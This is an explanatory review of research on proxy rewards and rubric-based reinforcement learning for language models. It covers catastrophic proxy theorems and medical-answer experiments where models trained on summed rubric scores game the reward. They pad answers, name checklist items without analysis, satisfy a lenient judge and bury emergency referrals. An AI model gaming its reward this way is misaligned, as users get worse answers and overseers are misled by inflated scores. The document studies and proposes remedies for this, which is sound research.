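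For two attributes with a cost of x + 1.1y, the frontier runs from (10, 0) to (0, 9.09). If the true utility is x + y, every state on the frontier is worth between 9.09 and 10, so no tradeoff proxy can lose more than about 9% of the best value. If the true utility is xy, both ends of the frontier are worth zero. The theorem doesn't strictly cover xy, because xy doesn't increase with x when y is zero. We can fix this by adding 0.01(x + y) and counting negative values as zero in the product. Maximizing the proxy x + y then leads to (10, 0), which is worth 0.1, compared with a best value of 22.8, and x + y is a 0.1-catastrophic proxy.

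In the paper's example, an AI system runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and its proxy increases with both. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but reduce the number of meals. The frontier includes a state with many meals and no satisfaction, and a proxy that increases with both can be highest there.

A tradeoff proxy can lead to the lowest feasible true utility only if some feasible state has more of one attribute and less of another when compared with each of the other feasible states. If the feasible set is a tilted rhombus, two of its corners have this property, but Cross and colleagues don't consider such shapes very natural. If a single feasible state has the most of every attribute, every tradeoff proxy leads to it.

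### From possible harm to likely harm

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. To estimate that likelihood, we would need to know how probable training makes each proxy. There is some evidence that training favours simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it.

Some existence results depend on very contrived proxies. Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can agree closely with the true value function almost everywhere and still be catastrophic if it has a thin spike at the worst state. They acknowledge that this proxy isn't particularly natural. The harmful proxy in the budget example is much more plausible, because x + y is about the simplest formula that includes both attributes.

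In that example, almost every weighted sum is equally bad. The frontier is a straight line, so a weighted sum is highest at one end unless the weights exactly match the costs. The danger is much smaller when the frontier curves outwards. If the limit is x² + y² ≤ 100, equal weights lead to the best state for xy, worth 50, and giving x twice the weight of y still leads to a state worth 40. Designers who know the right attributes but not the right formula should therefore worry most about attributes that trade off against each other at a constant rate.

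The theorems also describe the limit of very strong optimisation. Suppose that, in the budget example, a system picks a state at random from those with the highest proxy scores, treating all feasible states as equally likely to begin with:

| Choice of state | Average true utility (xy) |
|---|---|
| Any feasible state | 7.6 |
| Top 10% by proxy score | 14.4 |
| Top 1% | 8.3 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.0 |
| Highest score only | 0 |

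A system that chooses in this way is called a quantilizer. Cross and colleagues suggest such designs as an alternative to maximising a proxy, but the percentage is hard to choose because the best value depends on the true utility.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate a lower bound, D/p, on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain. p is the average chance that a highly capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for the outcome where this chance is highest. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the true reward required for safety. The second's is the average true reward from optimising an unrelated proxy, plus half a standard deviation.

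If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, and therefore at least 2.3 million preference labels.

However, the theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a reward but still treats the groups as independent. In the attribute model, by contrast, a formula as short as xy gives the value of every state, so the bound is a poor guide to how much information a designer needs to capture an interaction between known attributes.

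Marklund and colleagues also leave open what happens when, as is usual, developers stop training early and deploy a model with fixed weights. Such a model is no longer explicitly optimising its reward, although it might behave as if it were. The attribute model probably describes training better than deployment, and then only when the attributes compete for something limited, such as space in a short answer. A model that is still learning can often improve on several attributes at once.

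A policy also produces many answers, whereas the attribute model describes a single state. Neth suggests treating each attribute as an average to allow for uncertainty, but notes that people may also care about correlations between attributes. The two medical chatbots described earlier have the same average for each attribute, yet only one of them helps anybody. An interaction can therefore do serious harm even when every attribute's average is far above its floor.

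## What happens when a language model is trained on a sum of rubric scores?

Researchers now train language models on rewards with the same form as the proxy x + y in the budget example. Each reward is based on a rubric, a checklist of written criteria for a good answer. A second language model, called the judge, checks which criteria a response meets, and a formula turns the results into a reward. This makes reinforcement learning possible for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

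In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the source of the standard method, a language model writes a rubric for each question and labels every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. According to the model's instructions, omitting something essential invalidates the response. But because the scores are summed, a response that misses an essential criterion loses only the points for that criterion.

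### From verdicts to a reward

The usual reward is a normalised weighted sum:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ)/(sum of the positive weights)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion i holds and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is negative if the criterion describes something to avoid. The formula raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that responses with different patterns of verdicts can receive the same sum.

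The training algorithm is often group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, typically eight or sixteen. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If every response gets the same reward, all the results are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

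### Why cheap criteria come first

If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ and all weights are positive, its expected reward is the sum of wᵢpᵢ divided by the total weight W. Increasing pᵢ therefore raises the expected reward at a fixed rate, wᵢ/W, regardless of how hard the criterion is to meet or what else the response contains.

Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. One checks for the right decision about emergency care, and the other nine check for easy additions, such as a reminder to drink water. A response with the right decision and three additions scores 0.4. A response with the wrong decision and eight additions scores 0.8, so GRPO favours it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, because points from other criteria make up for the failed one.

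The highest possible sum still requires meeting all ten criteria, but the policy may take a long time to get there. If each criterion has its own logit, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to that logit is wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/W. With equal weights, the gradient for a criterion that the policy meets half the time is about 13 times the gradient for one that it meets 2% of the time. About 85% of groups of eight responses would also contain none that meets the rarer criterion, so GRPO would have no example of it to reinforce. Shang and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which training stalls on mediocre but likely outputs.

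### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small language models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The medical rubrics came from the RubricHub dataset and typically had 20 to 30 criteria per prompt. Each run used GRPO for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. A model called Doubao-mini judged the responses during training. The paper repeated the main experiments with three random seeds.

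The researchers evaluated the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which form the same kind of checklist as the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of consensus criteria, which measure whether the response makes the right decision for that user. The researchers kept the consensus criteria out of training and used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to assign both scores.

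| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| 4B, trained on the sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| 8B, untrained | 31.4 | 62.5 |
| 8B, trained on the sum | 36.4 | 29.5 |

If appropriateness is the true reward and the untrained model (the model before rubric training) is the reference policy, this is reward hacking. Most of the decline came early. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and saved checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

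The 4B model's answers also grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including the one against burying the emergency referral.

Judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained 4B model's medical answers. Among pairs with a consistent winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 94% of the time.

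The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. Appropriateness fell only about 8 points, from 78.0 to 69.8, when judged by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. Doubao-lite passed the untrained model on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on, and this share rose to about 45% after training. The model probably learned to satisfy a lenient judge as well as to meet easy criteria.

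### What the reward pays for

Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100. They compared the sum with two alternatives. The first groups the same criteria without rewording them and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria. The second, the researchers' proposed method ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description.

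| Edit to the answer | Sum | Groups, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If the effects add up, an answer that loses its key advice and gains one named item scores about 6 points higher under the sum. Grouping removes the reward for naming an item, but deleting the key advice still barely lowers the score. This is probably because many groups had already failed for some other reason and could not lose any more points.

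### Changing the formula but not the criteria

The researchers then trained the 4B model on several other versions of the reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One holistic score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

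Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7 points.

To set the new weights, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria zero weight, and turned criteria that asked for needless tests into small penalties. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of all criteria. If all weights were initially equal, the change would raise the critical criteria's share of the positive weight to about 38%, and a response could still earn the other 62% without meeting any of them.

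Raising a criterion's weight also achieves little if the judge can't tell whether a response meets it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence on the average reward is its weight multiplied by its gain, which is the difference between the judge's average scores for responses that meet it and those that don't. If a judge passes 95% of the responses that meet an easy criterion and 5% of those that don't, the gain is 0.9. If it passes 90% and 60% for a subtle criterion, the gain is 0.3, so the subtle criterion needs three times the weight of the easy one to have the same influence.

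Other kinds of reweighting might still work, even though one set of fixed weights failed. *MetaRubric* (2026), for example, describes a method that shifts weight during training towards the kinds of criteria that the policy keeps failing.

The researchers also tried adding a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the untrained model. When the policy was trained on the sum, the strongest penalty restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the policy had learned little. With a moderate penalty, the policy trained on the sum scored 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage, while the one trained with ProRubric scored 48.0 and 30.5. Limiting optimisation and improving the reward therefore seem to work better together than either alone. Under the strongest penalty, ProRubric's advantage shrank to 4.3 points, below the 5-point threshold the researchers had set in advance.

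Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The examples came from RubricHub, which had kept the response with the highest rubric score from each set of six. Picking the best of six responses optimises the rubric far less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do, which may be why it didn't reduce appropriateness. Some of the gain may also come from the quality of the original responses. Fine-tuning matched ProRubric on HealthBench coverage but lowered scores elsewhere, including a 12-point drop for the 8B model on a test of graduate-level science.

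### Paying for complete groups

ProRubric uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to sort each checklist into two to five dimensions, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding what to do next. Let qᵢ be 1 if the response complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, and let Wₖ be the total weight of the criteria in dimension k, ignoring minus signs. The reward is

R = sum over k of (Wₖ/W) × (product of qᵢ over the criteria in dimension k)

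where W is now the sum of all the Wₖ. If the policy complies with each criterion independently with probability pᵢ, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to pᵢ is

(Wₖ/W) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in dimension k)

The reward for meeting one criterion therefore depends on whether the policy meets the others, an interaction that the plain sum lacks. Suppose 20 equally weighted criteria form five dimensions of four. Under the sum, meeting a criterion adds 0.05 to the reward. Under the product, it adds 0.025 on average if the policy meets each of the other three criteria in that dimension half the time, and about 0.146 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. The product rewards the policy for finishing a dimension that is nearly complete, but gives very little guidance on one that the policy is bad at.

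This formula is an idealisation, because the judge reads a description of each dimension and returns a single verdict. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the dimension whatever else the response contains. These clauses can penalise behaviour that no original criterion mentions, such as ordering a needless test. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5.

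One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233, and ProRubric sorts them into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 |
| Explaining the possible causes | 118 |
| Describing the expected examinations and tests | 36 |
| Communicating clearly | 20 |

An answer fails the first dimension if it presents the situation as non-urgent. But the total score is the sum of the dimension scores, so an answer that fails to recognise the emergency can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%.

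ProRubric scored 36.8 on appropriateness, which is better than training on the sum of rubric scores but still far below the untrained model's 54.1. At 8B, it scored 45.8, compared with 62.5 for the untrained model. Answers from the 4B model trained with ProRubric still averaged 9,800 characters. By the earlier definition, ProRubric reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

The experiments don't show that a strict AND is necessary. Giving each dimension one of four levels of credit produced an appropriateness of 36.3, about the same as all-or-nothing credit. The single holistic score did as well as ProRubric at 4B and slightly better at 8B, with 47.6. What these rewards have in common is that no criterion earns points entirely by itself. (Another approach, in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), represents dependencies between criteria as a graph.)

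Putting every criterion into one dimension gave an appropriateness of 36.9 but reduced coverage to 33.5. In about two thirds of the groups of eight responses, every response received the same reward, so those groups gave GRPO no training signal. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for sparse rewards in general, which can reflect the quality of the whole response but slow learning.

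### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubric training could make answers worse, but they explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with RubricHub rubrics, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the judges' verdicts.

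At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. With the weak judge in medicine, the share of these judgments that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

In a third of the incorrect verdicts, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted a response with only one. The judge can therefore miss an interaction within a single criterion, before any formula adds up the scores. This is also a problem for grouping, because it relies on the judge to enforce many requirements at once.

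A better judge did not solve the whole problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts when it didn't. Without the rubric, its average ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
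| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics omit. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or undesirable content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly.

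This evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, and comes from one training run per setting. The panel's instructions may also have contributed to the reversal. The instructions listed conciseness as one of five qualities to rate and required the judges to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one.

### Weighing the two explanations

The disagreement is about two of the causes described at the start: a formula with no term for the interaction, and a reward that lacks one of the interacting features. Grouping a rubric's criteria for the referral and for conciseness can reward the combination, but grouping cannot add a conciseness criterion if the rubric lacks one.

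The best evidence that the formula is at fault comes from the experiment that grouped the criteria without rewording them. The holistic scoring result is more ambiguous, because a judge that gives one overall score may mark an answer down for padding even if the criteria don't mention it. ProRubric's result is also ambiguous, because its failure clauses can add requirements.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also provides the best evidence that missing criteria are to blame. It added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the sum otherwise unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised its score from 36.8 to 43.1. This suggests that the two remedies do not fix the same problem, since combining them should then have helped much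 less.

Both explanations are probably right about these medical rubrics, and each remedy alone recovers roughly 30% of the loss. However, the researchers note that the added criterion is an unusually favourable test because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. The criterion also responds mostly to length. The training judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on it, 82% after the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only 57% after they deleted the key sentence. When GPT-5.6-luna scored the trained models, grouping added about 8 points and the new criterion only 3.6, which favours the explanation that the formula is at fault.

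The training judge is a third possible cause. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduce known biases into a judge to study how policies exploit them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, switching to the stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. The ProRubric experiments used the same training judge throughout, so they can't show how much a better one would have helped.

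*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores on the same rubric. This comparison can't detect every kind of failure. If a response really meets eight easy criteria but misses the important one, both judges will give it the same high score.

### Other tasks and other judges

ProRubric also trained separate 4B models for science, dialogue and writing. It compared the domains using four general criteria: answering the main request first, suiting the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful material and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how the score on these criteria changed from the untrained model, and how often each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum.

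| Domain | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

In science, regrouping or holistic scoring with the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Science rubrics are shorter, and their criteria often require a derivation, so just naming an item earns no points. The researchers suggest that long groups of demanding criteria overload the judge. The two judges' verdicts also differ almost completely on whether training on the sum made the science answers worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to give the added completeness more weight than the extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna does not.

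Writing is the clearest exception. Adding unrequested material raised the writing reward by 18.9 points, close to the 22.7 points in medicine, yet training on the sum improved the writing. An incentive to add material therefore isn't enough to predict harm. The researchers suspected that writing models might weave new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but where the material appeared made little difference in their tests, and they leave open why writing is an exception.

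Language models judged all these results. On HealthBench's own test of judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure of agreement). It did worst on the theme of complex responses (0.45 against 0.57), which is a concern when training makes answers much longer. Judges disagree about whether ProRubric's medical answers are better than the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%.

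The models in the ProRubric experiments were also small. For a larger model, the emergency decision might be as easy as the reminder to drink water, which would weaken the incentive to replace one with the other. A larger model might also be better at finding easy points. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion parameters against the weak judge, and the share of new credit that the panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. They didn't repeat the comparison with and without a rubric for the larger models, so it is unclear whether compensation shrinks as models improve.

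## How can a reward respect dependencies between criteria, and at what cost?

A weighted sum doesn't encode which criteria depend on which, so a reward that respects dependencies must get that information elsewhere. The most detailed design needs a map of the dependencies between criteria. A simpler one needs only labels marking the essential criteria, and the simplest assumes that every criterion must hold.

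### Links between criteria

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* proposes GEAR, a method that treats a rubric as a graph. Each link runs from a parent criterion to a child criterion whose value depends on it. For example, credit for using evidence should depend on whether the response has its facts right. Each link has a retention factor λ, the share of the child's score that the response keeps if it fails the parent. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for an activation link, where the child applies only if the parent holds.

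The judge gives each criterion a score p between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the criterion holds. Working from parents to children, it then calculates an adjusted score q for each criterion i:

qᵢ = pᵢ × product over parents j of (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ)

With probability qⱼ the parent holds and the child keeps its full score. Otherwise the child keeps only the fraction λ of its score. The reward is the usual weighted sum with q in place of p. For example, if a child scores 0.9, its parent scores 0.1 and the link is strong (λ = 0.2), the child's adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.252.

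| Type of link | Child's score if the parent scores 0.1 | Child's score if the parent scores 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weak prerequisite | 0.576 | 0.864 |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.252 | 0.828 |
| Activation | 0.09 | 0.81 |

With yes-or-no verdicts, the formula contains exactly the term that a plain sum lacks. Let a and b be 1 if the response meets the parent and the child, and 0 otherwise, with weights v and w. Before dividing by the total weight, the reward is

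va + λwb + (1 − λ)wab

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain sum. Setting it to 0 puts all of the child's weight on the product ab, but meeting the parent criterion still earns points on its own.

A penalty can even produce a crossover. Suppose giving clinical advice earns 2 points but activates a 5-point penalty for omitting a warning about uncertainty. Advice then adds 2 points to an answer with the warning and subtracts 3 from one without it. But GEAR can't represent substitutes, such as two tests when either would be enough. Substitutes require a negative product term, and a link between two positive criteria can only produce a positive one.

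### Tests of GEAR

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks. They compared GEAR with a plain sum and with hard gating, which uses the same graph but gives a child no credit at all when the judge decides that the response fails its parent. These are the scores for the Qwen model, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Plain sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
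|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-500 (medicine) | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| WritingBench | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| PLawBench (law) | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |

The order was the same for the Llama model on every benchmark. When the researchers rewired the links at random, the Qwen model's HealthBench score fell to 55.8, so withholding credit arbitrarily doesn't help. With the original links but the same retention factor for all of them, it scored 60.4.

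A developer can get part of this gain without changing the formula, by writing each dependency into the text of the child criterion and then adding up the scores as usual. In another experiment, this scored 70.2 averaged over both models and all three benchmarks, compared with 66.5 for the original sum and 73.3 for GEAR, so it recovered more than half of the difference.

The paper also measures leakage, which is the credit or penalty a criterion contributes when its parent has failed. It takes every link where the judge scores the child at 0.5 or more and the parent below 0.5, and averages the child's contribution as a share of the rubric's positive weight. Leakage was 0.0922 for the plain sum and 0.0032 for GEAR, which is 96.5% lower.

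This result mostly confirms that GEAR does what its formula specifies, because the measure uses the same graphs and judge scores as the reward. The reduction is still surprisingly large, since one failed parent removes at most 80% of a child's score through a strong link and 40% through a weak one, and 70% of dependent criteria have only one parent. Activation links, or children with several failed parents, must therefore account for much of the reduction. On human-labelled cases, leakage fell by 88%, from 0.082 to 0.010.

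Qwen3-8B built the graphs and scored the criteria during training, while the larger Qwen3-32B scored the final answers. With models from other families in all three roles, GEAR still beat the plain sum by 5.9 points. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. This comparison is better evidence than the leakage figures that the answers improved, although the paper notes that the comparison measured how well answers seemed to follow the rubric, not whether experts found them correct.

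### A label on essential criteria

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, need to know only whether each criterion is essential or additional. They multiply the weighted sum by a mask, which is either 0 or 1:

reward = mask × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ)

The mask is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Points from additional criteria therefore cannot make up for failing an essential one. If recognising the emergency were an essential criterion in the earlier car-accident example, an answer that missed it would get zero instead of most of the points.

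Many rubrics already contain these labels, so the mask takes little work to add. But it treats every additional criterion as if it depended on every essential one. It also gives zero whether a response misses one essential criterion or all of them, so training can't reward partial progress on them.

The mask can be harsher than it looks because Yu and colleagues first stretch each criterion's scores within a group of responses so that small differences count. If the raw scores on a criterion vary, only the best response on that criterion can reach 1. A response that scores slightly below the best on two essential criteria can therefore lose its whole reward, even if both raw scores are above 0.9.

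A vision-language model with about 30 billion parameters, trained with this method on three datasets, scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than the same model trained on a reward for correct final answers. The comparison gives little evidence about the mask itself, because the new method also added criteria for intermediate steps and used programs to check many of them. Isolating the mask's effect would require training with and without it on the same criteria and verdicts.

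### Assuming that everything must hold

An older method needs no labels or links. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, combined separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They call a response good in one respect if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(rᵢ − rᵢʳᵉᶠ), where rᵢ and rᵢʳᵉᶠ are the scores of the response and the reference. The combined reward is

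u = sum over i of log σ(rᵢ − rᵢʳᵉᶠ)

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so u is the log probability that the response is good in every respect, if the separate judgements are independent. Under a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the exponential of the reward, which turns the sum back into a product. The policy therefore behaves as if the reward had an interaction term, although it has none.

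Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities, and another beats it 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. The raw scores are log odds, and they add up to 4.4 for both responses (2.2 + 2.2 and −0.2 + 4.6). Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.81 and about 0.45, so at a penalty strength of 1 the transformed reward favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. An excellent score on one quality can't make up for a bad score on another, because the product is never larger than its smallest factor.

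Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to be helpful and harmless, using a range of KL penalties. The transformed sum did better than the raw sum at every penalty strength when a separate model judged the answers. Training on the raw sum usually made the model either less helpful or less harmless.

They acknowledge that separate rewards cannot determine a logical AND in general, because each reward contains information about only one criterion. If a response has a 50% chance of being good in each of two respects, the formula gives a 25% chance that it is good in both. The true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and it is zero if the labellers who find the answer helpful are exactly the ones who find it harmful.

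### Unequal gains

Even a designer who wants a plain count of criteria may not get one from a sum with equal weights. As described earlier, a criterion has more influence if it has a larger gain, meaning that the judge's scores separate success from failure more sharply. Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between two responses into three parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = Δ̄(Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/K + (1/K) × sum over k of (Δₖ − Δ̄)(Yᵢₖ − Yⱼₖ) + noise

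K is the number of criteria, S is how many of them a response meets, and Δ̄ is the average of the gains Δₖ. Y is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise. The first part of the sum favours the response that meets more criteria. The second part can favour either response, depending on which meets the criteria with the larger gains. In a test with Mistral-7B as the judge, the sum ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the second part favoured the better response and 86% when it favoured the worse one.

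Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain lowered the share of groups that the reward ranked perfectly from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the rescaling used the correct labels. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

They instead limit how far any one score can move the total. Their method divides all the scores in a group of responses into a low and a high cluster and uses the cluster medians as limits. Suppose one response scores 3, 3 and −3 on three criteria and another scores −3, −3 and 12. The raw totals are 3 and 6, so the response that meets only one criterion wins. The limits here are −3 and 3, so the 12 is reduced to 3 and the totals become 3 and −3.

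This raised the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.3% to 77.2%. Mistral-7B trained with this method scored 52.2 on WritingBench, compared with 45.8 when trained with the raw sum and 43.3 without training. The method solves a different problem from GEAR, because it treats ranking by the number of criteria met as correct. It prevents one very confident verdict from outweighing two ordinary ones, but two trivial criteria can still outweigh an important one.

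Unequal gains also affect rewards that account for dependencies. If responses that fail a subtle parent criterion still get an average score of 0.6 on it from the judge, the child criterion keeps 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68% of its score, even with a strong link.

### Judge errors and missing signal

Requiring several criteria to hold together makes a reward more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If each of ten verdicts is independently right 95% of the time, a response that meets all ten criteria has a 40% chance of losing its reward, while one that fails a single criterion has only a 3% chance of passing. Under a plain sum, one wrong verdict changes the reward by only a tenth of its maximum.

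Yu and colleagues report figures for a real judge that fit this pattern. After training, the judge got 95.0% of individual criteria right, but it got every criterion right in only 87.3% of responses. With about three criteria per response, independent errors would give about 85%. The untrained judge got 71.7% of criteria right and made no errors in 51.9% of responses. Independent errors would give 35%, so its errors must have been concentrated in certain responses.

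A strict conjunction can also leave GRPO without a training signal, because it often gives every response in a group the same reward. The last column of this table assumes that the policy meets each criterion 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Criteria that must all hold | All verdicts right | Groups of eight with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
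| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 4 | 81% | 11% |
| 6 | 74% | 37% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% |

This happened to most groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* when all the criteria formed one dimension. Small dimensions reduce the problem, but each additional dimension adds points that can offset a failure.

GEAR avoids most ties by using fractional scores. Prerequisite links also keep part of the child criterion's weight, λw, as a main effect, which is one of the simpler terms that can help a learner find an interaction. The drawback is that a response can still earn some credit for a child criterion when it fails the parent.

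### Dependencies that nobody wrote down

A rubric with 11 criteria has 110 possible links, counting each direction separately. GEAR's graph builder first gives each criterion a role, such as core requirement or optional extra, and rules out links that make no sense between those roles. On HealthBench this left about 21 candidate links per rubric, and the model kept about 11 of them.

Two people checked 180 of the links the model had kept across the three benchmarks and judged 91.7% of them valid. They did not check links the model had rejected or never considered. If a link is missing, the reward treats the two criteria as independent, just as a plain sum does, and the leakage measure can't detect the problem because it covers only links in the graph.

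Grouping criteria takes less detailed information, but someone still has to decide which ones belong together.

### Why hard gating lost and grouping won

On HealthBench-500, hard gating scored 2.1 points below a plain sum. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the criteria without rewording them scored 8.9 points above one. Both studies trained small models on medical conversations, but they differed in several ways:

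| | Hard gating | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| Criteria per rubric | About 11 | Typically 20 to 30 |
| Training judge | Qwen3-8B | Doubao-mini |
| Verdicts | One per criterion, combined by a formula | One per group |
| Credit lost when a criterion fails | Its own and that of its dependants | The whole group's |
| Main measure | The same kind of rubric as in training | Separate criteria written by physicians |

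The difference in measures probably explains much of the conflict. On coverage, which is closer to the measure in the GEAR study, grouping gained only 1.7 points. A reward that withholds points until the basics are right could easily lower a rubric score while improving the answers. The GEAR study can't show whether hard gating did this, because its blind human raters compared only GEAR and the plain sum.

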